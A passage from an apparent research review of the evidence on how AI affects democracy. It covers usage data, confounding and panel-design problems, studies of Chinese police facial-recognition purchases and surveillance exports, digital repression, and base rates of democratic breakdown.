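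Income probably accounts for much of this association. *Global Automation Atlas* (2026) reports that the International Monetary Fund's index correlates at 0.91 with the logarithm of income per head. The atlas's own measure of how far AI could affect a country's work correlates at 0.90 with the Fund's index, but this drops to 0.42 after adjusting for income.

Usage data are closer to real exposure. Microsoft estimates the share of people aged 15 to 64 who use generative AI from anonymised records of activity on its products, adjusted for internet access and the devices people own. Microsoft (2026) put the share in early 2026 at 70.1 percent in the United Arab Emirates, 63.4 percent in Singapore, 48.6 percent in Norway and 47.8 percent in France. The country with the highest share is an absolute monarchy, but some of the world's most secure democracies also rank near the top.

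The gaps in these data are related to politics. *Measuring AI Diffusion* (2025), which describes Microsoft's method, warns that the company's records are limited in Russia and Iran, and partly in China. Microsoft assigns the regional average to countries for which it has too little information, so several countries in Sub-Saharan Africa have identical values, as Our World in Data's *Estimated share of working-age adults who use generative AI* (2026) notes. Including these countries makes the sample larger but adds no information about differences within their region.

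The sample in a study of AI use depends on which company's figures the study uses. Anthropic and OpenAI publish figures for their own chatbots, Claude and ChatGPT. *The Jagged Global Economy* (2026) compares 141 countries and had complete data on Claude use for 114, on Microsoft's measure for 106 and on ChatGPT use for 88.

Anthropic (2026) finds that income per head explains differences in Claude use well, and that 1 percent more income is associated with 0.7 percent more use. Strauss (2026), in *Does GDP per Capita Really Predict AI Adoption?*, replies that this does not hold among middle-income countries in the same data. Something else must therefore explain the differences among those countries. The *Anthropic Economic Index report* (2025) lists regulation and public trust among the likely reasons for uneven use, and both depend partly on politics.

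Usage data are also a poor measure of surveillance, the harm that worries many people. A country where few people use chatbots may have face-recognition cameras on every main street. Records of surveillance deals are more relevant.

Scores of political risk from AI cannot be used to estimate whether AI harms democracy, because they are based on assumptions about how it does. For example, *AI-amplified democratic backsliding*, a pilot index published on the forum LessWrong, scores countries on how vulnerable they are to effects such as mass job losses and greater inequality.

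### Why random errors make effects look smaller

Suppose a researcher sorts countries by their recorded use of AI, and the top group averages 60 percent and the bottom group 20 percent. Some countries are in the top group only because their recorded figures are too high, and some are in the bottom group only because theirs are too low, so the true averages might be 50 and 30 percent. If the top group scores 4 points lower on democracy, the researcher will calculate an effect of −0.1 points for each percentage point of AI use (−4/40), when the correct figure is −0.2 (−4/20).

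Country and year effects make this worse, as they did for income. If 95 percent of the variation in a readiness index is real and the two sets of effects remove 90 percent of all the variation, the same calculation as for income shows that only half of the true effect remains:

(0.95 − 0.90) / (1 − 0.90) = 0.5

Random error in the AI measure can hide an effect, but it is a poor explanation for a negative finding like Chehoudi's. Sadegh-Zadeh and colleagues simulated extra noise in their readiness measure and found that it would weaken their associations without reversing them. Errors related to politics, such as missing data on autocracies or a measure that awards points for open government, could shift an estimate in either direction.

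### State capacity as a confounder

State capacity is a government's ability to tax, administer, police and carry out its decisions. Governments with more of it find it easier to adopt AI, and capacity can also affect democracy directly. A study that leaves it out will attribute some of its effect to AI:

bias = (capacity's effect on democracy) × (slope of capacity on AI)

The slope is how much more capacity a country tends to have when it has one more unit of AI. An example is easier to follow if all three quantities are in standard deviations, a unit for the typical spread between countries. Suppose that one more unit of capacity raises democracy by 0.5, perhaps because a competent state can run clean elections and enforce court rulings. Countries with one more unit of AI have 0.6 more capacity, and AI itself lowers democracy by 0.20. Then:

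bias = 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.30

estimated effect = −0.20 + 0.30 = +0.10

AI harms democracy in this example, but the study finds that it helps.

Among autocracies, the bias may have the opposite sign. A capable autocracy has police who obey orders and officials who can reward loyal citizens, so capacity may help a dictator survive. If one more unit of capacity lowers democracy by 0.5 there, the bias is −0.30, and AI will appear to harm democracy considerably even if it has no effect. A study that pools all countries mixes the two biases, so its result depends on how many autocracies are in the sample.

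Country effects reduce the problem in Chehoudi's study because they remove stable differences in capacity. Bias remains if capacity grew fastest in the same countries as AI, or if a government's initial capacity affected its democracy later, for example by helping the country through an economic crisis.

### Why controlling for capacity is risky

Controlling for state capacity can reduce confounding, but it may also remove some of AI's effect. AI may itself raise capacity by helping officials find tax evaders or identify protesters, which would make capacity partly a mediator.

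Suppose that in autocracies one unit of AI lowers democracy by 0.10 directly. It also raises capacity by 0.4, and each unit of capacity lowers democracy by 0.5. The total effect is:

−0.10 + 0.4 × (−0.5) = −0.30

A researcher who holds capacity constant will estimate an effect of only −0.10 and miss two thirds of the harm. Holding it constant would hide the mechanism that Chu and colleagues propose, in which AI strengthens the state's control over society.

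Controlling for capacity can also introduce a new bias. If two autocracies have equal capacity but one uses much more AI, the other must have got its capacity some other way, perhaps from an oil boom that paid for a larger police force. If oil money also affects democracy, the comparison mixes the effect of AI with that of oil, even if AI use and oil wealth are otherwise unrelated.

*The Chancellor Trap* measures administrative capacity with the United Nations' index of digital government, which has a correlation of 0.89 with the Oxford index of AI readiness. If a researcher used the UN index as a control and the Oxford index as the measure of AI, only about 21 percent of the variation in AI readiness (1 − 0.89²) would be left for estimating its effect. The standard error of that estimate would be about 2.2 times as large as if the two indexes were uncorrelated.

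A better approach is to measure capacity before AI could have affected it and allow countries that started with high and low capacity to follow different trends. This does not adjust for later changes in capacity unrelated to AI. Researchers can report estimates with and without a control for current capacity, but the true effect may lie outside the range between them.

### When AI reaches every country at once

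Year effects absorb worldwide changes, including any harm that AI does to all countries equally. Suppose AI-generated propaganda crosses borders freely and lowers every country's democracy score by five points on a 100-point scale. The year effect falls by five points, and the estimated effect of AI is zero.

No country escaped the harm, so measuring AI more precisely or adding more countries would not help. If the year effects were left out, the estimate would mix the harm with every other worldwide trend.

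This problem was smaller for older technologies. Railways and telephone networks took decades to spread, so at any time some countries had them and others did not. A company can release a new AI model in a hundred countries on the same day.

AI adoption ranges from over half of working-age people in Singapore and the United Arab Emirates to under 10 percent in many lower-income economies, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. If AI's harm to democracy depends on how many people in a country use it, a panel study can detect that harm by comparing countries with different adoption rates. But these rates depend heavily on income and infrastructure, so the comparisons are especially open to confounding.

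AI's effect on a country's democracy may depend little on how much people there use it. Voters can read AI-written propaganda without opening a chatbot, and the people who produce it may live abroad. In that case, a study that compares countries by local AI use will underestimate the harm, even if it controls well for income.

### Shocks that affect countries differently

A related problem can make AI look harmful when it is harmless. Year effects assume that a worldwide event moves every country's score by the same amount, but a financial crisis might hurt democracy badly in one country and hardly at all in another. A more realistic model replaces the year effect with:

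sensitivity(i) × shock(t)

Suppose a crisis lowers democracy by 4 points in one group of countries and by 2 points in another. Over the same years, AI use happens to rise by 30 points in the first group and by 10 in the second. In a model with ordinary year effects, each point of AI use will appear to lower democracy by 0.1 points (−2/20), even if AI had no effect.

In *The Output Convergence Debate Revisited*, the economists Pesaran and Smith re-examined the effect of democracy on income. With country and year effects, they reproduced the original long-run benefit of democracy. The benefit shrank and lost its statistical significance only when they let each country respond to common shocks in its own way. Democracy may still affect income, but this well-known result depended on the assumption that common shocks affect all countries equally, which few readers would notice.

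Pesaran and Smith's method needs many years of data from each country, and they dropped every country with fewer than 20. Chehoudi's data cover 14 years, so the same rule would exclude all 72 countries.

Shocks may also be regional, as when several neighbouring countries democratise together. Researchers can give each region its own year effects, but *Measuring Geopolitical Alignment and Economic Growth* (2025) points out that these may shrink the estimated effect of democracy on income, because democracy often spreads by region. Surveillance AI might spread the same way if governments copy their neighbours. Regional year effects would then remove part of surveillance AI's real effect from the estimate, along with the shocks.

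### Countries with a published strategy

Chehoudi's choice of countries could itself have produced a negative result. A government may publish an AI strategy because its AI industry is growing fast, or because it is becoming more open and now publishes more of its plans.

Take four equally common kinds of country:

| AI industry | Government | Publishes a strategy? |
|---|---|---|
| Growing fast | Becoming more open | Yes |
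| Growing fast | Not becoming more open | Yes |
| Growing slowly | Becoming more open | Yes |
| Growing slowly | Not becoming more open | No |

Among all four, AI growth and openness are unrelated. Among the three that publish a strategy, half of the countries with fast-growing AI became more open, while all of those with slow-growing AI did. A researcher who studied only these three would conclude that AI holds back openness.

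Nobody knows how strong this bias is, and governments publish strategies for many other reasons, such as pressure from investors or neighbours. But the bias is possible because whether a country was in the sample depended on later events. Canada published what is usually considered the first national AI strategy in 2017, seven years after Chehoudi's data begin. Repeating the analysis with every country that has a democracy score and a measure of AI would show whether the result depends on the selection.

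The finding also may not hold for poor countries with weak states, because the sample consists of governments that publish AI strategies, and these tend to be richer and better organised than others.

### Effects that differ between countries

Chehoudi's conclusion about parliamentary systems suggests that AI's effect may depend on a country's institutions. One reason to expect this is that a parliament can usually remove a prime minister at any time, while a president normally serves a fixed term and may have more freedom to misuse new powers.

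However, parliamentary systems are common in Europe and presidential ones in Latin America, so a difference in how much AI harms democracy under each system might reflect income, the age of the democracy or the independence of the courts. Country effects remove the direct influence of these stable traits on democracy, but not their influence on how much harm AI does. A convincing test would compare parliamentary and presidential countries with similar incomes and courts, and a sample of 72 countries allows few such comparisons.

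If AI's effect on democracy grows over time, a harmful effect can look beneficial. Suppose adopting AI lowers a country's democracy score by 2 points in the first year and by 4 more in the second. Country A adopts AI in 2018 and country B in 2019. In 2019, A's score falls by 4 points and B's by 2. Only B's use of AI rose that year, and its score fell by 2 points less than A's, so AI appears to have helped. Models with country and year effects average many comparisons of this kind with better ones. De Chaisemartin and D'Haultfœuille have developed methods that avoid the bad comparisons, but these methods need some countries whose exposure stays the same for a while, and few countries now meet that condition.

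### Do less democratic countries accept AI more readily?

In all of these models, AI changes politics, but politics may also change how readily people adopt AI. *Democracy and AI Acceptance* (Kiss and Rosa-García, 2025) uses a survey of 48,340 adults in 47 countries, conducted between November 2024 and January 2025. It compares each country's average answers with its EIU democracy score, which ranges from 0 to 10.

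People in less democratic countries were more accepting of AI. The table gives the change in each attitude for one extra point of democracy, with standard errors in brackets:

| Attitude | No controls | All controls |
|---|---|---|
| Acceptance of AI | −0.133 (0.021) | −0.046 (0.018) |
| Belief that AI is trustworthy | −0.173 (0.020) | −0.068 (0.022) |
| Willingness to trust AI | −0.179 (0.029) | −0.044 (0.032) |

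The controls include age, education, income per head and how much people know about AI. Adding them reduces each association by more than half, and the one for trust is no longer statistically significant. With all the controls, a five-point difference in democracy scores is associated with a difference of only 0.2 to 0.3 points on a scale from 1 to 7.

Kiss and Rosa-García then replaced the 2024 democracy scores with those for 2017, before the AI boom, and found much the same pattern. Chatbots cannot have affected politics in 2017, so they cannot be the reason these countries were less democratic. A third factor could still explain the pattern. For example, the economies of many of the less democratic countries have grown quickly in recent decades, and people who have seen new technology make them richer may welcome more of it. The study controls for income but not for income growth.

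The sample of 47 countries is also small for the full model, which has 11 explanatory variables. The respondents came from online panels, which in poorer countries probably overrepresent educated people in cities. Kiss and Rosa-García describe their results as correlations. They also cite a survey of eight European countries in which people in flawed democracies had a more positive attitude to AI than people in full democracies, but did not trust AI solutions more.

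If the pattern is real, it offers another explanation for Chehoudi's finding. Governments that face less public resistance may adopt AI faster. If the same governments were also becoming less democratic for unrelated reasons, a panel with country and year effects would show AI and democracy moving in opposite directions. However, a citizen's acceptance of AI is not the same as a government's decision to buy it. To test the explanation, researchers would have to check whether countries that were less democratic in 2010 adopted AI faster afterwards, and whether their democracy was already declining before they did.

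### Data that end in 2023

OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, so chatbots were widely available throughout only the last of the 14 years in Chehoudi's study. In most of the earlier years, AI meant mainly research and specialised systems such as face recognition, translation and software that selects posts on social media. None of the data cover today's AI agents, which can carry out long tasks with little supervision.

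Democracy scores also react slowly. *Panel data models with randomly generated groups* (2025) estimates that about 90 percent of a country's score carries over from one year to the next. If AI began to push scores down by a steady amount each year, the share of the eventual effect visible after a given number of years would be:

visible share = 1 − 0.9^years

Of the eventual change in a country's democracy score, 10 percent appears after one year, 27 percent after three and 65 percent after ten. The estimate comes from data for 1975 to 2000, and scores may move faster now. At the estimated rate, even if chatbots had begun to affect democracy everywhere in January 2023, a panel ending that December would have captured only about a tenth of the eventual change.

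## Records of AI surveillance purchases

Police forces and exporters leave records when they buy and sell surveillance equipment. Four economists have used such records in two studies, one of police contracts within China and one of deals between countries. In both, they had to account for causation in both directions, because governments buy surveillance equipment when people protest, and people may protest less when the police are watching.

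Comparing cities that bought face recognition with cities that didn't can make the technology seem to increase protest even if it reduces it. Suppose that face recognition prevents a quarter of protests. A city that would have had 20 protests a year buys it and has 15, while a calmer city doesn't buy it and has 10. A researcher who compares the two will find 50 percent more protest in the city with face recognition.

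Comparing the angry city before and after the purchase can produce the opposite error. If its police bought the technology after an unusually bad year, the next year would probably have been calmer anyway, so even useless technology would appear to have worked.

### Unrest and police purchases in China

In *AI-tocracy* (2023), Beraja, Kao and colleagues studied quarterly data on 344 Chinese prefectures, the level of government below the province. They drew records of 9,267 protests, demands and threats between 2014 and 2020 from GDELT, a database that software compiles from news reports worldwide. They also searched nearly three million government contracts from 2013 to 2019 for those with 7,837 companies that make facial-recognition AI. Police and other security agencies had signed 28,023 of these contracts. In one 2018 contract, a police department in Heilongjiang province ordered a system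 that would cover at least 30 million people.

They first tested whether unrest leads the police to buy more facial-recognition AI, using an equation like the one for country panels, with a constant for each prefecture and each quarter. When unrest in a prefecture was one standard deviation higher, its police bought 0.20 standard deviations more of the technology in the next quarter, with a standard error of about 0.04. Purchases were only slightly higher before the unrest, jumped in the quarter after it and then fell back. The police therefore seem to have been reacting to unrest rather than preparing for it.

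Unrest is very unevenly spread. The average prefecture had 2.4 recorded events per quarter, with a standard deviation of 18.5. An increase of one standard deviation was associated with roughly 0.7 extra contracts, compared with an average of 1.7. Few prefectures ever see an increase that large, so a small number of turbulent places may account for much of the estimate.

### How the weather helps

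A third factor could still drive both unrest and purchases. A building boom, for example, might cause wage disputes and also increase the police budget. Beraja and colleagues therefore used the weather as an instrument for unrest, as others used lightning for mobile coverage. A thunderstorm can stop people from protesting, and it has no obvious connection with the police budget.

The researchers started with 18 weather measures, such as rain, wind and visibility, and combined them with one another and with whether unrest occurred elsewhere in China on the same day. They included unrest elsewhere because weather makes no difference on a day when nobody wants to protest. There were too many combinations to choose from by hand, so they used LASSO, a statistical method that keeps only the most useful predictors. The best predictor was thunder on a day with unrest elsewhere.

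With this instrument, the estimated effect of unrest on purchases rises to between 0.35 and 0.38. But the result depends on how the method randomly divides the data. Across 100 divisions the median estimate was 0.24, so the published figures come from a division that happened to give a high result. The median is the better guide, and it is close to the ordinary estimate of 0.20.

Bad weather might also affect purchases in other ways, such as by reducing local tax revenue. Beraja and colleagues controlled for local income and revenue, and the estimates hardly changed. They also found that weather alone, without the information on unrest elsewhere, did not predict purchases. It probably would have if storms led the police to buy equipment for some other reason. This part of the study shows convincingly that unrest leads Chinese police to buy facial recognition.

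### Do the purchases reduce unrest?

The second question is harder, because the police choose where to install the technology. Beraja and colleagues asked whether weather that favours unrest has a smaller effect in prefectures whose police had already bought more AI:

unrest = a × AI stock + b × weather + c × (weather × AI stock) + prefecture effect + quarter effect + error

Here "weather" is the amount of unrest that the weather predicts, and "AI stock" is everything the police had bought up to the previous quarter. The estimate of b is 0.92, so favourable weather is followed by more unrest. The estimate of c is −0.23, with a standard error of 0.115. One standard deviation more AI therefore reduces the effect of favourable weather by about a quarter:

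0.23 / 0.92 ≈ 0.25

The 95 percent interval for this reduction runs from almost nothing to about a half, and the result narrowly misses significance at the usual 5 percent level. It becomes significant when the model controls for population, but the interval is still wide with every control included, at about 2 to 54 percent.

Cameras strengthen the effect of AI. A one-standard-deviation increase in cameras and AI together reduced the effect of the weather by about 60 percent. Cameras alone made no detectable difference, as one would expect if the police need software to identify the people they film.

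These estimates measure how sharply unrest responds to the weather, not how much unrest there is. In average weather, prefectures with one standard deviation more AI had only 0.008 standard deviations less unrest, or about 0.15 fewer events per quarter (about 6 percent of the average). This difference becomes statistically insignificant once the model controls for population. Police also buy AI where they expect trouble, which would hide a reduction in unrest, so the difference is not a fair estimate of AI's total effect. The study is therefore evidence that AI dampens surges of unrest, but it does not establish how much unrest AI prevents overall.

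Prefectures that buy a lot of AI may also differ in other ways, such as having more competent governments. To check this, Beraja and colleagues looked at AI bought by hospitals, schools and other agencies outside the police, and found that it did not significantly weaken the effect of the weather (−0.044, with a standard error of 0.030). This is reassuring, but the interval for police AI is wide and includes −0.044, so the data do not clearly show that police AI weakened the effect more than other AI did. Past unrest made no difference to the effect of the weather, and controlling for police hiring left the main result nearly unchanged.

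The unrest counts also depend on what journalists report. If the local governments that bought face recognition also got better at keeping protests out of the news, recorded unrest would fall even if actual unrest did not. Beraja and colleagues found similar results for protests, demands and threats, which censors probably treat differently. This makes censorship a less likely explanation but does not rule it out.

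### What one autocracy cannot show

These prefectures all had the same national regime throughout the study, so the results cannot show whether AI helped that regime survive. Beraja and colleagues say they do not think China owes its political stability mainly to AI.

The design also misses some effects within China. If news of the cameras frightened people in every prefecture equally, the quarter effects would absorb the change. But if protesters moved from well-equipped cities to neighbouring ones, the study would count the move as a reduction in protest.

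Other governments might get weaker or stronger results than China did. Chinese police have large budgets, detailed records on citizens and courts that rarely rule against them. A poorer autocracy might buy the same system and lack the staff to act on its alerts. But it might gain more than China did if it never had a network of informants and the software partly replaces one. In a democracy, lawsuits and angry voters might restrain police who used face recognition against protesters, but nothing in the Chinese data measures how much.

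The study does suggest that Chinese demand could affect other countries through exports. Companies that won a police contract after local unrest released about ten more software products over the next two years, an increase of 49 percent, and became about three times as likely to start exporting.

### Who sells surveillance AI, and to whom

*Exporting the Surveillance State via Trade in AI*, by Beraja, Kao and colleagues, tracks exports of surveillance AI. Its 2025 version has the fullest results. No customs code exists for AI, so the researchers built their own record of deals. They began with the 1,300 sources behind a 2019 report on AI surveillance by the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, an American research institute, and confirmed 313 deals. They then searched the websites and news coverage of every company in the report, which raised the total to 1,377, and did the same for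 a commercial list of 2,878 surveillance AI companies. Software extracted the countries, companies and dates, and research assistants checked each entry. The final record has 1,636 deals between 2008 and 2021, with 36 exporting and 136 importing countries.

To test the software, the researchers read 206 sources about Google that it had classified as containing no deal, and found two mistakes. This is good evidence that they missed few deals in the sources they had. The test can't detect deals that nobody announced, and secret police have little reason to announce their purchases.

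American companies may also keep quiet about sales to dictators for the sake of their reputation. When Beraja and colleagues left out the United States and compared China with other exporters, they got very similar results.

Announced deals are a poor measure of how much surveillance technology a government bought. Prices are available for only about 5 percent of the deals, and a purchase of a few cameras counts the same as a purchase of a national database. Some buyers are private companies, and the records don't show whether the buyer ever turned the system on.

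The averages per country, for the 100 largest economies, do not fit the idea that surveillance AI goes mainly to dictators:

| Deals per country, 2008–2021 | Strong democracies | Weak democracies and autocracies |
|---|---|---|
| All exporters | 18.2 | 8.5 |
| From China | 1.6 | 2.2 |
| From the United States | 2.4 | 0.8 |

Strong democracies (those with a Polity score of at least 7) make more than twice as many deals to import surveillance AI as weak democracies and autocracies do, probably in large part because they are richer. A researcher who only correlated the number of deals with a country's level of democracy would probably conclude that surveillance AI goes with freedom. Even among weak democracies and autocracies, about three quarters of the deals are with suppliers from countries other than China.

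China's exports do lean towards less democratic countries, though. Beraja and colleagues measured the lean like this, where each term is the share of countries that buy anything at all from the exporter:

lean = (AI to weak democracies and autocracies − AI to strong democracies) − (the same difference for other advanced technologies)

Subtracting the difference for other technologies removes any general tendency of the exporter to trade with one kind of regime. With controls for the importer's income and distance, the lean is 0.222 for China (standard error 0.103) and −0.015 for the United States (standard error 0.077). China is about 22 percentage points more likely to sell surveillance AI to a less democratic country than its other exports would suggest, although the 95 percent interval runs from 2 to 42 points. The United States has no detectable lean. The difference between the two exporters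 is statistically significant in a model that includes both.

The contrast between Chinese and American exports existed before 2018, when Microsoft became the first of three American companies to restrict such sales on ethical grounds. In deals before that year, China's lean was 0.166, just short of statistical significance, and American exports leaned towards strong democracies by 0.230. The restrictions by Microsoft, IBM and Google may have contributed to the contrast in later deals.

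### Purchases during unrest

Beraja and colleagues found that autocracies and weak democracies were more likely to buy Chinese surveillance AI in years of greater unrest. A one standard deviation increase in unrest raised the probability of a deal by 7 percentage points, or by 9 when the model included a separate time trend for each country. They found no unusual imports in the years before the unrest. Strong democracies did not buy more during unrest.

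This resembles the result for Chinese police, but the measure of unrest is broader. It covers 12 of GDELT's 20 event types, including investigations and coercion, and one of the sample headlines is about police in Laos arresting eight activists. Some of the recorded unrest is therefore repression. A government that starts a crackdown and buys cameras for it would look in these data as if it had bought them in response to unrest.

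Beraja and colleagues found no such pattern for American AI, and they also conclude from this that countries in turmoil want Chinese AI in particular. The American estimate, 0.110 with a standard error of 0.152, is too imprecise to support that conclusion. A substantial increase in purchases from the United States is quite possible.

### Did the technology weaken elections?

The most alarming result concerns 46 weak democracies and autocracies. Beraja and colleagues compared the quality of their elections in 2005–2007 with the years around 2020, using an index built from the NELDA data. Quality fell by 0.556 for each standard deviation of Chinese AI deals made in years of high unrest. That is a big drop, since the typical spread between these countries is about 0.6. Here are the main variations:

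| Deals during high unrest and the change in election quality | Estimate | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| All Chinese deals | −0.556 | 0.209 |
| Chinese "smart city" deals only | −0.206 | 0.240 |
| All US deals | −0.671 | 0.360 |
| Chinese deals, peaceful elections only | −0.774 | 0.197 |
| Chinese deals, fair elections only | 0.091 | 0.340 |

The technology may have caused the decline, a government that was already becoming more autocratic may have bought the technology, or unrest may have led to both the purchase and the decline.

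If the technology was responsible for the decline, the decline should come after the purchase, and a second test supports this. In a panel of about 1,050 country-years, AI deals made during unusually high unrest were followed by worse elections in the next few years, but deals made in years of average unrest were not. Technology alone does not easily explain this difference, because cameras bought in a calm year are still there when unrest comes. The results for smart-city systems, which governments explicitly buy, are insignificant in the comparison over the whole period but significant in the panel.

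Beraja and colleagues also counted countries that became consolidated democracies. They found one among the 21 countries that bought more than the median amount of Chinese AI during high unrest, and five among the other 23. If the purchases made no difference, a gap at least this large in the same direction would still appear by chance about 11 percent of the time.

Several results suggest that governments bought AI as part of a wider effort to tighten control. The same countries also imported more Chinese weapons during unrest, which facial-recognition software would not explain. Deals with American companies were also associated with declining election quality, so the technology's origin may matter less than the buyer's intentions. Beraja and colleagues favour this view and call the purchases and the decline "joint outcomes" of a move towards greater political control. They could test it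 by checking whether elections were already getting worse before the first purchase, but they do not report doing so. Their check of earlier years covers only imports before unrest.

Unrest could also explain part of the result directly. The index lowers a country's score for riots after an election and for violence that kills civilians, so turmoil reduces measured election quality by definition. In the comparison over the whole period, scores for peaceful elections fell most, while scores for fair elections, which include whether the opposition could run, did not clearly fall. Unrest is less likely to be the whole explanation, however, because in the panel fair elections did get worse after purchases during unrest, and controlling for each country's total unrest does not weaken the main estimate. That control is crude, though, because the deals in question all come from turbulent years.

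Together, the tests best fit the explanation that governments respond to unrest by tightening control and buy surveillance AI as part of that response. The technology may make these crackdowns more successful, but none of the tests separates its effect from that of the other measures.

### Digital repression and the survival of autocracies

If surveillance keeps dictators in power, their regimes should collapse less often. Frantz, Kendall-Taylor and Wright (2020) tested this for 2001 to 2017 in the V-Dem working paper *Digital Repression in Autocracies*. They combined six expert-coded indicators of what governments do online: censoring, monitoring and shutting down social media; filtering and shutting down the internet; and running state-controlled alternatives to social media.

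This index does not measure AI. A government can score highly by switching off the internet, and South Sudan's average score is higher than China's. The results are therefore only indirect evidence about facial recognition or automated monitoring.

Frantz and colleagues found that when a regime's digital repression score rose by one unit, slightly more than a standard deviation, its chance of facing any protest the next year fell by 4 to 6 percentage points, from an average of 58 percent. They compared each regime with itself over time, but the drop could still have come from governments becoming harsher in other ways at the same time.

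Governments that increased digital repression also used more torture and political killing. Frantz and colleagues think digital tools help the police find the people they want to arrest. That is plausible, and in Egypt the authorities reportedly hacked dissidents' phones before arresting them. But V-Dem's experts rated both the digital repression and the violence, and experts who came to see a government as more brutal may have given it worse ratings on both.

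The results for regime survival are weaker. Only 41 regimes collapsed in the period, about 3.7 percent per year. Across regimes, one more unit of digital repression was associated with a risk of collapse about 1.3 percentage points lower, a reduction of roughly a third. This result loses statistical significance when Frantz and colleagues use other standard methods. When they compare each regime with itself over time, the effect is close to zero and statistically insignificant.

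A rough calculation suggests that the comparison between regimes overstates the effect of digital repression, at least if that effect comes from preventing protest. Protests brought down 23 percent of the autocracies that fell in this period. Digital repression reduced the chance of protest by about 5 points out of 58, or 9 percent. If collapses caused by protest fell in the same proportion, the yearly risk of collapse would fall by:

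3.7 × 0.23 × 0.09 ≈ 0.08 percentage points

This effect of 0.08 points is about a sixteenth of the 1.3 points in the comparison between regimes. The true effect could be larger, because digital repression might also prevent coups or deter mainly the most dangerous protests. But it is at least as likely that regimes with strong security services both repress more online and survive longer for other reasons. An effect of 0.08 points would be impossible to detect with 41 collapses, so the near-zero result does not rule out that digital repression helps dictators survive.

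### Rising protest counts in China

Carrozza, Bruni and colleagues (2026), working with the Peace Research Institute Oslo (PRIO), doubt that AI has given autocrats the control many people expected. In *AI is neither the autocrat's silver bullet nor democracy's death sentence*, they point out that recorded dissent in China has kept rising as surveillance has become more sophisticated. In 2022, protests against pandemic lockdowns spread across the country despite heavy censorship, and some protesters openly criticised the national leadership. Carrozza and colleagues argue that surveillance makes organising harder but does not remove the reasons for protest, such as unpaid wages and seized land.

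The counts come from the China Dissent Monitor, run by Freedom House. By the end of 2025, Freedom House had recorded 14,347 events since June 2022, an average of about 1,000 per quarter. Its later figures imply about 1,540 in the second quarter of 2025 alone. To judge AI by such an increase, one would need to know how many protests would have taken place without it:

recorded protests = protests without surveillance × (1 − share prevented) × share recorded

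Suppose surveillance prevented no protests in one year and a quarter of them in the next, while the share recorded stayed the same. Recorded protests would still rise by half if the number people would have held without surveillance doubled (2 × 0.75 = 1.5). An increase of that size is possible in an economic slump. Freedom House found that wage protests in the four months before the 2026 Lunar New Year were up 60 percent on the year before. Protests over land seizures and forced relocation rose about fivefold between 2023 and 2025, according to *中國「異見」遍地開花！美NGO統計* (吳, 2026), a report on the Taiwanese news site Newtalk.

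The rising counts are therefore consistent with a moderate effect like the one in the Chinese police data, but they are evidence against stronger claims. If surveillance in the same example had gone from preventing no protests to preventing 90 percent of them, the number people would have held without it must have grown fifteenfold in a year, which is hard to believe. Carrozza and colleagues accept that surveillance may be preventing some protests, which is compatible with the position of Beraja and colleagues.

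The share of protests that get recorded can also change quickly. In February 2026 the Chinese authorities told social media platforms to remove posts that stir up negative feelings. Freedom House's *China Dissent Monitor 2026* (2026) recorded 846 events in the second quarter and 948 in the third, respectively 45 and 33 percent fewer than a year earlier. Freedom House attributes much of the decline to censorship and estimates that posts about protests on Douyin, the Chinese version of TikTok, fell by half. A rise in the counts could likewise come partly from better collection or looser censorship, so neither the earlier increase nor the decrease in 2026 is safe evidence of whether AI surveillance reduces protest.

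The monitor also has no earlier counts for comparison, because it began in June 2022, after China had installed much of its surveillance system. Its total counts a wage dispute at a building site the same as a march against the Communist Party. In the third quarter of 2026, workers led 44 percent of the protests and homeowners 27 percent. The police may tolerate many of these protests and use surveillance mainly against people who challenge the regime. If so, the total could rise while the protests that most threaten the party became rarer.

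Carrozza and colleagues see the greatest danger outside China, in semi-democratic countries whose governments could never have built such a system but can now buy one. Beraja and colleagues' trade data cover many such countries, but their main tests group weak democracies with full autocracies. Their comparison of elections includes 46 countries, and separating the two types would leave very few in each group, so the data do little to show whether Carrozza and colleagues are right.

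## How well regime change has been forecast

Anyone who forecasts that AI will bring down democracies needs to know how often democracies break down anyway. Political scientists have estimated this base rate and built models to identify the countries most at risk. The models rank countries by risk well, but most of the countries they flag stay stable. One project also checked experts' forecasts of harmful events and found that the experts expected about twice as many as occurred.

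### How often democracies break down

Treisman (2021), in *Is democracy in danger?*, counted democratic breakdowns between 2000 and 2018 in four datasets. One, the Lexical Index of Electoral Democracy, records whether countries meet certain electoral thresholds, such as competitive elections in which nearly all adults may vote. For Freedom House, a breakdown means that a country lost its "free" rating. The table approximates the number of democracies from the share of countries that each dataset counts as democratic.

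| Dataset | Breakdowns, 2000–2018 | Democracies in a typical year | Yearly rate | Breakdowns predicted from income and state capacity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Polity | 22 | about 90 | 1.3% | 22 |
| Freedom House | 22 | about 90 | 1.3% | 24 |
| Lexical Index | 31 | about 120 | 1.4% | 30 |
| V-Dem | 40 | about 95 | 2.2% | 19 |

In three of the datasets, about one in 75 democracies broke down each year. These rates are uncertain because they rest on few events. If breakdowns are independent, a true annual rate from 0.8 to 1.9 percent could plausibly have produced 22 breakdowns.

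The predictions in the last column come from a model that Treisman fitted to data up to 1999. Nobody could have made them in 1999, because they use each later year's figures for income and state capacity. But they test whether democracies failed more often after 2000 than their income and state capacity would suggest. Democracies did not fail more often than predicted in three of the datasets, but in V-Dem's data they failed twice as often. When Treisman added economic growth, the country's democracy score, the age of the democracy and its past breakdowns, the V-Dem prediction rose to 46, but two of the other predictions became too high. The close match in the first three rows therefore depends partly on the choice of factors.

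Three of the four datasets show no excess of breakdowns in these years, when the internet, smartphones and social media all spread. However, the Polity count of 22 is compatible with a true average of 33, so a new cause could have raised the rate by half without anyone being able to tell.

The way democracies end has changed too. In the Polity data, which go back to the early 1800s, coups account for 44 percent of breakdowns and takeovers by elected incumbents for 49 percent. In Freedom House's data, which start in 1972, the shares are 23 and 76 percent. Treisman finds that coups have become much rarer, while incumbent takeovers are not unusually common by historical standards. If AI mainly helps people who already hold power, a forecaster should start from the rate of incumbent takeovers rather than the rate of all breakdowns.

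### Rich and old democracies

An average of 1.3 percent describes few actual countries. Treisman estimated how the hazard, the chance that a surviving democracy breaks down in a given year, varies with a country's characteristics. In the Polity data, one unit more of the logarithm of income multiplies the hazard by 0.54. For a country with twice the income, that means:

hazard multiplied by = 0.54^(ln 2) ≈ 0.65

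A democracy that is twice as rich as another has about a third less risk of breaking down, if the two are otherwise alike. One extra percentage point of economic growth goes with about 8 percent less risk. The risk also falls as a democracy ages. About 73 percent of breakdowns in the Polity data, and 65 percent in V-Dem's, happened in countries that had been democratic for less than 20 years and had incomes below $10,000 per person.

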